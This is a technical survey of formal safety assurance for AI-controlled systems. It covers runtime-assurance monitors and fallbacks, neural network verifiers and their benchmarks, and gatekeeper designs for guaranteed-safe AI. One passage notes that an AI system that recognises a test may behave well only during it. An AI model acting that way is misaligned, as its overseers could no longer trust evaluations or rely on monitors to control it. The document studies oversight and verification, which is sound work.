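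Phan and colleagues show why the switches have to work together. They consider a small ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, its mission planner switches to a fallback that sends the rover back to the last charging station. The timing of this switch depends on a guarantee from the navigation layer that the return trip will use no more energy than the outward trip did. The navigation layer's fallback meets this guarantee, but its advanced controller does not, so navigation must switch to its fallback when the planner does. Otherwise, the rover can run out of power even if each switch works correctly on its own.

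Phan and colleagues proved that the rover in their model never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle. According to them, the Barron team, in its work on contracts, argued that the whole aircraft was safe by using a structured diagram of claims and evidence, which is less formal than a proof. The team discussed coordinated switching but did not use it in its case study.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined whether a neural controller with runtime assurance could pass military airworthiness certification. Their filter changes unsafe commands as little as possible and does not switch to a separate controller. They analysed two sections of the certification handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by itself. The filter fully addresses one, which concerns the plan for verifying the system's functions. The other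 requires evidence that the software does not contribute to hazards, and the filter helps only with hazards that its constraints rule out.

In the evidence that Rowanhill and colleagues list, published papers prove the mathematics of the filter, but its premises rest on expert judgement. To show that the safety constraint is the right one, engineers would submit a written specification, a peer review and the approval of the responsible authority. To show that the model of the vehicle is good enough, they would submit reviews and more detailed simulations. Rowanhill and colleagues analysed an abstract design, so no particular aircraft has been certified on the strength of their work.

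### DARPA's Assured Autonomy and the taxiing aircraft

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program applied both proofs and runtime monitors to vehicles with learned components. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the program's 18-month first phase. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on an aircraft that taxis by itself, and tested the methods in a simulator and on a small aircraft. When the methods detected an obstacle during the live test, the aircraft steered around it. When the camera image was noisy or obscured, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.

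*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the Collins part of this work in detail. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. The safety requirements are to stay on the runway or taxiway and to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

Three monitors estimate the same distance without using the network:

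- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred monitor.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. It is the last resort.

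A selector uses whichever monitor currently has the most trustworthy estimate. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary halts. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses the result when deciding whether to return to normal speed after an intervention.

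To test the design, the Collins team trained two versions of the network badly on purpose. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code is correct, and used a verification tool to check that the components' contracts fit together. These proofs establish that the system reacts correctly to the monitors' estimates, but not that the estimates are right. For example, they do not rule out a runway marking misleading the edge detector. The tests with bad training data covered only a few of the ways a network can fail.

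Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. The demonstration shows only that they could for taxiing, where GPS measures the relevant distance and halting is usually safe. Neither GPS nor halting helps much with a network that has to recognise pedestrians. An aircraft in flight cannot halt, so the team's next task in the program, avoiding other aircraft, required a separate avoidance function as the fallback and assumptions about how the other traffic behaves.

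Another first-phase project addressed the theorem's assumption about dynamics. HRL Laboratories put a monitor on a military off-road vehicle to measure how far its behaviour departed from the mathematical model used in the proofs. Such a monitor can detect that a guarantee no longer applies, but it cannot repair a wrong model. DARPA's program manager, Sandeep Neema, said after the first phase that the technologies still needed important work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and changing environments.

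### NASA's machine-checked proof

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the switch itself is safe. Their model covers the continuous motion of a drone and the discrete decisions of its software. It also includes a delay, because a real monitor takes readings at intervals of at most τ seconds.

Let S be the safety property and M the condition under which the untrusted controller may keep control. The engineer chooses a further condition, G, which must hold whenever the fallback takes over. The theorem reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller claims:

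1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. From any safe state, the untrusted controller keeps S true between readings, and whenever M fails, G holds.
3. From any state in which G holds, the fallback keeps S true for as long as it runs.

G serves as the recoverable set. If an engineer proves the three claims for a particular drone, the safety of the complete system follows without repeating the induction.

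The second claim concerns a controller about which nothing is known, so it requires some limit on what that controller can do within τ seconds. NASA's examples assume a maximum speed. In one, a drone may fly freely inside a circle, and a fallback turns it back towards the centre when the monitor finds it outside. A warning zone surrounds the circle, and the drone must never cross the zone's outer edge.

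The warning zone must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover between two readings plus the diameter of its turning circle. If the drone's speed is at most 20 metres per second in each of the two horizontal directions, it can travel up to 14 metres in the half second between readings. If it turns at 0.5 radians per second, its turning circle is up to 113 metres across, so a warning zone 127 metres wide is sufficient. The free-flight circle must also have a radius of more than 160 metres, because otherwise the drone might circle the centre without ever facing it.

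The other two examples concern a drone that follows another and a drone that sidesteps oncoming traffic. In the first, the team found while trying to prove safety that the designers had to add a limit on τ. The team also proved a rule for systems that hand control back to the untrusted controller. For such systems they can show that the fallback has at least one way to restore the condition M, which is weaker than showing that it always will.

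These proofs are about simplified models. The circle example ignores altitude, and the model of the turn ignores wind. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industrial systems. Ancel (2024) reports flight tests by other NASA researchers in which a highly assured system monitored an unassured commercial autopilot on small drones and intervened when the estimated risk passed a threshold. The hazards it tracked included loss of navigation, loss of the control link and dangerous proximity to obstacles. This system ranks several possible responses by risk, which is more flexible than the single switch in the proof, but the proof does not cover this approach.

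### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, gives industry a common description of these designs. It replaced a 2017 edition, which the Collins team had followed, and ASTM lists it as active. The standard applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process, such as a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a human pilot.

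The standard requires four assured components around the complex function: the monitor, the switch, the fallback and an input manager. The input manager checks incoming data before the monitor and the fallback use it. It discards values outside their valid range, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with one another and with known models of behaviour. These checks support the assumption that the monitor reads the true state, though a wrong but plausible value can still get through.

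Designers must also work out where the protection applies. For each fallback i, they determine the set Fᵢ of conditions in which they can show that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor j, they determine the set Mⱼ in which they can show that it detects misbehaviour. The system's coverage is

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each Fᵢ corresponds to the recoverable set of one fallback. The theorem assumes that a monitor can detect when a fallback is needed. The formula makes this an explicit condition, because the fallback is useless otherwise. The standard also requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the completed recovery, and to detect failures in the assured components.

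F3269-21 does not require a formal proof of any of this. Designers turn its rules into requirements for their own aircraft and verify them with accepted engineering practices, so a system can comply through tests and reviews. The standard does not cover integrating hardware and software. It also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

In return, the 2021 edition allows manufacturers to change the complex function after certification with as little renewed approval as possible. This is valuable for a network that its makers retrain often, and companies have begun building systems to meet the standard. Shield AI (2025), which makes autonomy software for military aircraft, describes an internal project to develop a multi-monitor system that complies with F3269-21. Its account covers work in progress and includes no independent evaluation.

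The standard forbids using such a system outside its coverage. If an aircraft has to operate in conditions where no fallback can recover it, or where no monitor can detect the danger, its safety depends on how the network behaves.

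## Proofs about the neural network itself

If no fallback can recover an aircraft from its situation, the evidence for its safety has to come from the network flying it. Researchers have built programs called neural network verifiers that prove claims about how a network behaves.

### How a verifier answers a query

A query consists of a network, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier must either find an input in X whose output lies outside Y or prove that there is none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proving that none exists is harder, because X normally contains too many inputs to try.

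Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies an activation function to the sum. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly solves queries about weighted sums alone, but activation functions make the queries difficult. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active and outputs z if z is positive. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero.

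A ReLU neuron is linear whether it is active or inactive, so a verifier can split the query into one case for each state, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes impractically long on some networks.

A network with one input and two neurons shows how verifiers avoid most of the cases:

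h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 2, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.2.

1. **Bound each neuron by numbers.** On this range h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. So y is at most 2 − 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the property. The estimate is poor because h₁ = 2 requires x = 2, whereas h₂ = 0 requires x ≤ 1.
2. **Bound each neuron by straight lines.** On this range, h₁ is never above the line ⅔(x + 1), and h₂ is never below the line a(x − 1), for any slope a from 0 to 1. So y ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − a(x − 1). If a = ⅔, the x terms cancel and y ≤ 4/3. This is better but still above 1.2.
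3. **Split on the first neuron.** If x ≤ 0, both neurons output zero and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x, and the slope a = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every x from −1 to 2.

The proof needed two cases instead of four, because the bounds settled the second neuron without a split.

The second step is an example of bound propagation. In a deep network, the verifier carries such lines through layer by layer. The third step is branch and bound, in which the verifier splits any case whose bounds are too loose and drops each new case as soon as its bounds prove the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine the two methods and run them on graphics processors. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also optimises the slopes of the lines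 automatically. Many tools look for a counterexample first, because a search takes little computation. If the limit in the example had been 0.9, trying x = 1 would have disproved the property at once.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, was the first realistic system for which verifiers became useful. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks as a possible replacement, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

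According to Katz and colleagues, earlier verifiers could handle only about 20 neurons. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. While searching for a solution, it temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits on a neuron, considering each of its possible states separately, only after repeated repairs. The researchers often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons fixed the state of all the others.

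The table shows most of the ten properties they checked, with run times added up over all the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
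| Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer | none |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

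The property that failed in the 35 networks was too strict. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

All of these are behaviour claims in the weaker form. Katz and colleagues did not show that following the advice prevents collisions, which they left to future work.

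### What verifiers could do in 2026

Three tools in the 2026 competition answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The set includes the queries that Reluplex could not answer. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but the algorithms have also changed a great deal.

The competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of queries. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. In the main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries, and 1,982 of those answers were proofs. This 94 percent success rate does not apply to networks in general, because participants propose the queries and choose many of them to suit current tools.

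The difficulty varies widely between sets:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | correct advice in given regions | 186 of 186 |
| Estimator of remaining life for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | stable, monotonic or bounded output | 62 of 62 |
| Image generator joined to a network that checks its images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | the image shows an obstacle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
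| Classifier for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | same label after small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A large network with five varying inputs can be easier than a smaller one with thousands of them, because fewer of its neurons can change state within X. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The queries about it covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

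Most queries about images concern local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. This property is useful, but it does not cover images that are not close to the chosen examples.

Verifiers have made much less progress with transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The competition includes two vision transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced a standard type of layer with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60 percent of images correctly in a ten-class task. The queries allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

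The competition's language set, safeNLP, has two networks. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer throughout a box that contains several rephrasings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new rephrasing could produce numbers outside the box. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes a step "towards" verifying large GPT models. Their report describes no queries about a model that generates text.

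### Analysing the network and the vehicle together

To prove that a vehicle is safe, a verifier has to include its motion. This is the stronger behaviour claim, M ∥ p₀ ⊨ S, in which the network's commands change the vehicle's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. Closed-loop verifiers usually proceed as follows:

1. Start with the set of all states in which the vehicle might begin.
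2. Bound the commands that the network could output for any state in the set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach by the next control step.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then return to step 2 with the new set.

The computed set must include every reachable state, and it normally includes some unreachable ones too. The next step starts from this enlarged set, so the error accumulates. Suppose a vehicle is x metres off course and the network moves it by u = −x/2 at each step. The true offset halves each time, so if it starts between −1 and 1 metre, it is within a millimetre of zero after ten steps. But suppose the verifier stores only the range of each quantity. For the first step, it adds the range of x (−1 to 1) to the range of u (−0.5 to 0.5) and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends almost 58 metres in each direction.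 It grows because the stored ranges don't record that u is negative whenever x is positive.

Good tools preserve most of this connection between state and command, but they can't preserve all of it when the motion is nonlinear. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four closed-loop verifiers on 12 problems. One of them, CORA, had these results:

| Problem | Network | Time covered | Result | Run time |
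|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from the car ahead | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding an altitude | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | no answer | 95 s |

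In the docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time". CORA also proved that a network can balance a pole on a cart, but only after the team cut the range of each of the four starting values to 40 percent of its original width, so the proof covers less than 3 percent of the original starting states.

Another problem involves a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft starts about 130 feet above another one and is descending. Over the next ten seconds, it must not come within 100 feet of the other's altitude. Assuming the pilot follows the advice with medium acceleration, CORA proved that the aircraft meets this requirement for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but found violations for 25.5 and 28.5.

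For the fastest descent, the equations of the problem show that no network could have avoided the violations, because the starting state lies outside the viability kernel. Even if the network immediately advised the strongest climb, the aircraft would be less than 100 feet above the other one after two seconds. A closed-loop analysis can therefore fail because of the vehicle or the specification, and someone has to determine the cause.

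These proofs also cover only seconds of operation. A guarantee without a time limit needs a further argument, such as a Lyapunov function, which can be a trained network that a verifier checks.

### The problem of scale

Most useful properties still cannot be proved for large networks, and even moderate-sized ones take a lot of computation. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen assembled queries about six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out. The highest timeout rate for any one network was 14 percent.

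The guarantees were also modest. One of the networks labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and for 66 percent the verifier could prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel. When Kaulen trained the same architecture to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it labelled only 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. These figures are far from the failure rates that aviation requires, and they concern only small changes to known images.

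Verification has arguably improved faster than this comparison suggests, but its worst case is still exponential, and the networks in use have grown much faster than the ones that verifiers can handle. ACAS Xu queries that once took hours or days now take less than two minutes. In the robot problem, training a network on whole sets of states instead of single states cut the verification time from 412 seconds to 2.

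A different reply is to verify only a small network in an important position. The designers of safeNLP suggest that a verified classifier could screen inputs to a larger language system. The proof would then be a behaviour claim about a component of the envelope, and the large model would stay unverified. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that direct verification of large, general-purpose models faces severe problems of scale and specification, so formal methods should concentrate on parts whose correct behaviour engineers can specify.

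### Perception has no formula

Even an infinitely fast verifier needs someone to define the set X of inputs and the set Y of acceptable outputs. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write properties in terms of distances and angles. For a network that processes camera images, X would have to be the set of all images that show a runway, which is as hard to define as the set of images that show a pedestrian.

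Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image a person has labelled. If the person is right, and the changes are too small to turn a runway into something else, every image in the neighbourhood should get the same label. But the neighbourhoods are tiny. One set in the competition translates camera movement into pixel changes, which is closer to what happens on a real robot. Its example movements are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

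Another approach replaces the camera with a second network. The competition includes a controller for a taxiing aircraft, the same task as in DARPA's Assured Autonomy demonstration. Researchers trained an image generator to produce the camera view for a given position and heading, with two extra inputs for changes in the surroundings. They then joined the generator to the controller, so the combined network computes a steering command from four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. This lets the researchers state a property without mentioning images, for example that the command stays close to the value given by a simple formula in the position and heading.

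Using an image generator makes the query meaningful and small, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which excludes wet tarmac or a low sun if it never learned to produce them. The generator also becomes part of the trusted base, although it is itself a learned component.

Zheng and colleagues propose writing the specification for the whole system. They point out that safety requirements concern objects and how they move, not pixels. Engineers can write a formula for "the aircraft stays on the runway" but not for "this image shows a runway." In their proposal, the perception network reports objects and positions to conventional software, along with its uncertainty and the conditions under which its reports should be reliable. Engineers write these expectations as a contract and verify the rest of the system assuming the network meets it. The network should also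 be able to report "unknown" when the conditions do not hold.

This is a good way to decide what to specify, but it does not show that the network meets its contract, and Zheng and colleagues say that such contracts are not guarantees by themselves. Evidence about the network still has to come from tests and statistics, which are limited by sampling. With a contract, though, engineers know which errors matter. For example, a ten-centimetre error in the runway's position may be harmless, while a missed runway edge is not.

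### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and it rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the computer adds first. A graphics processor may add thousands of terms in a different order from an ordinary processor, so the same weights and input can produce slightly different outputs on the two.

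A safety margin can cover this difference. In the two-neuron example, the verifier proved y ≤ 1 but the property only required y ≤ 1.2, so the property holds for any implementation whose rounding error is below 0.2. For a large network, someone has to prove a bound on the rounding error, and a property that holds only narrowly may fail in the deployed program.

The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the required range by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that their reference program also uses floating-point arithmetic, so borderline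 cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

The verifier's own rounding is a separate source of error. Reluplex used double precision because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. Its developers, Katz and colleagues, regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it became too large, but they state that this does not guarantee a correct answer. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say that their tool's results are sound despite rounding, but only on ordinary processors.

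Programming errors add to the risk. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and α,β-CROWN had one. False proofs are especially hard to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can reject a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. To catch more errors, they have added queries with known answers and queries with hidden counterexamples.

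Checkable certificates would remove the verifier from the trusted base. A verifier would output a proof along with its answer, and a much smaller program would check the proof in exact arithmetic. For the two-neuron network, the certificate could consist of the split at x = 0 and the slope a = 1 for the case x ≥ 0. A checker would need only a few lines of code to confirm both bounds. It would not matter how the verifier found the bounds or who wrote the verifier. This could become more important as AI systems write more of the tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the AI programming tool Claude Code to produce Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition and had no incorrect results, but this evidence covers only a few thousand queries and doesn't prove the program correct.

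Such a certificate still describes the network as a function on real numbers, so the deployed program's rounding error must be bounded separately. Certificates for large networks can also be long because they must record every split. Katz and colleagues proposed certificates as future work in 2017. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still described requiring proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

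## Gatekeeper designs in guaranteed-safe AI

Proof certificates are also central to guaranteed-safe AI, which is meant for systems much more capable than a collision-avoidance network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that tests cannot show such systems to be safe. Testers can overlook a serious failure, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

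Researchers have used the word "gatekeeper" for two designs. One certifies a trained AI before deployment, and the other checks each action while the AI is operating. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a related guardrail, in which a learned model estimates how likely an action is to cause harm.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe system consists of an AI and three other parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier guarantees that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

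In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. The specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to a policy in a world model m, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes ψ(π, m), or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permissible set, such as all values above 0.9999.

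For each state and action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because engineers sometimes don't know the probabilities. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 metres on a wet one. If engineers know that the road is wet 1 percent of the time, one distribution is enough, and a plan to brake 25 metres from a wall has a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash. If they have no idea how often the road is wet, the model has to include a distribution for every possible frequency. The verifier must then use the worst case, so only a plan that brakes at least 50 metres from the wall passes.

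Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check every possibility. This avoids having to predict people accurately, but a long list makes the verifier reject many harmless actions by the AI.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The numbers are not comparable between columns.

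| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | judgements of a group of people | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for a few simple properties | tests with randomised details |
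| 4 | models proved consistent with the laws of physics | logical formulas with uninterpreted neural parts | automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | the same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | would cover every input if it ran forever |
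| 7 | | everything people might want in any context | as level 6, but searches the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | | | as level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" states that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 7 verifier would eventually find every failure, but if someone stops it after a week, nobody knows how much it has missed. At level 8, a formula gives that amount. The paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI is looser, since it also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation.

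A strong verifier can be combined with a learned world model or a partly learned specification. Dalrymple and colleagues count an earlier proposal by Bengio as a central example of guaranteed-safe AI, although neural networks learn its world model from data, so the model reaches only level 2 unless it passes additional checks. They also allow a neural network to define a concept in the specification that is hard to write down. A car could therefore have a level 9 proof that it will almost never hit a pedestrian, even though an unverified network determines what counts as a pedestrian.

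Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built world models at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because a handwritten model of a car's brakes may assume a dry road. It reaches level 4 only when someone has proved that it agrees with the physics of the tyres and the road surface.

### Certifying the AI before deployment

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI to build such systems. In the program's original plan, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the gatekeeper as a workflow that ends in the decision to deploy an AI:

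1. Experts and AI models write the world model and the specification together. These AI models have roughly human-level ability, and people review every change.
2. A training procedure turns another AI model, possibly one with far greater than human ability, into an autonomous system that is easy to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that this system meets the specification and records the proof as a certificate.
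4. A formally verified program checks the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the system goes into operation.

Because a checker verifies the proof, people don't have to trust the AI that searches for it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checker can consist of a few hundred lines of handwritten code. People do have to trust the world model and the specification, so the workflow limits how capable the AI models that help write them can be.

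If p₀ is the trained system and I is the set of conditions in which it might start, the certificate proves that

for every C in I: P(p₀ causes an unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable risk. This is a behaviour claim with a probability attached.

Verification in this workflow is hard to scale, as it is for other claims about behaviour, especially since Dalrymple wanted to start from the largest AI models available. He planned to make the trained system easier to verify, for example by pruning it or distilling it into a smaller network. The verifier would also return cases that violated the specification, for use as extra training examples.

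"Unsafe" needs a definition too. Dalrymple's example of a specification requires that

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The comparison with doing nothing ensures that the AI is not blamed for accidents it had no part in, but it works badly for an AI that flies an aircraft. If the aircraft would crash without control inputs, doing nothing would also harm everyone on board, so an AI that flies it into a mountain still meets the specification with respect to harm to the passengers.

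Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition that avoids this. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a chosen default and another action would have led to a better outcome. With a safe landing as the default, flying into the mountain counts as harm. But someone has to choose the default for every context, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying the definition to a complex world model would be "a challenge".

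### Checking each action during operation

In a footnote to the same plan, Dalrymple describes a gatekeeper based on Black-Box Simplex. Before each action, the verifier must certify that a backup controller could very likely still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

Dalrymple presents the gatekeeper design as one way to build the autonomous system in his workflow. The certificate would then cover the neural network, the verifier and the backup together. A certificate for the network alone has to show that the network chooses well in every situation, whereas one for the combination can use induction, as in the proof of Black-Box Simplex. The combined certificate is an envelope claim because it needs no facts about how the network chooses.

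*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers both designs without giving them separate names. Its formal definition involves certifying a policy, but Dalrymple and colleagues also write that the verifier must approve any output before it can affect the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI includes verification both before and during operation. A claim that a gatekeeper makes an AI safe may therefore rest on a proof about the AI or on a proof about the check on its actions.

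The check must finish before the action is due, which limits how detailed the world model can be. The F-16 simulator was probably already too slow for 15 aircraft, and a model of a national electricity grid would have many more parts.

The backup became more important in Dalrymple's revised plan, which made training a backup policy an explicit objective. This policy would take over whenever verification of the main policy failed. It would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. The revision also lowered the required standard of proof by accepting verifiers from level 7 upwards, and changed the subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design".

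### When the world model is wrong

Because a guarantee depends on the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it operates and disabling the AI if observations contradict the model. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they also call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

In their example of a self-driving car, the monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for. If it is not, the backup takes over and has to meet a smaller core specification. The backup has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Because the backup takes over when the main model has failed, a backup verified in that model could fail for the same reason as the AI it replaces.

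The monitor must notice the problem early enough for the system to respond safely. If a car's world model assumes a dry road, sensors may reveal the wet surface only when the car brakes, and by then the car may be too close to a wall to stop. Monitoring works best for errors that show up before they become dangerous, such as those caused by a gradual change in how the car responds to steering.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose limiting how long a guarantee has to last. The AI operates for a fixed period, and at the end it must pass verification again, shut down or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify and leave less time for errors in the world model to matter. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

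(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability is about 96 percent for an hour of operation but only 42 percent for a day. Small risks also add up in this way when a verifier certifies before each action that the backup will "very likely" succeed.

Even when periods are short, the specification must also require the system to end each one in a recoverable state, because otherwise the switch to a safe mode may come too late.

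### Bengio's probabilistic guardrail

Bengio's guardrail is meant for situations too complicated for a proof. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, June 2025) reported that Bengio had launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI, which would predict what will happen without pursuing any particular outcome. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), the model could work alongside an autonomous AI agent, estimate how likely the agent's actions are to cause harm, and block those that are too risky.

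Part of the mathematical basis comes from a paper on Bayesian oracles listed by Mila, Quebec's AI institute. A Bayesian model considers many hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a posterior probability, which measures how plausible it is given the data. But two plausible hypotheses can differ on whether an action is dangerous, and nobody knows which is true. The paper proposes searching for a hypothesis that is both cautious and plausible, and using it to bound the risk under the true one.

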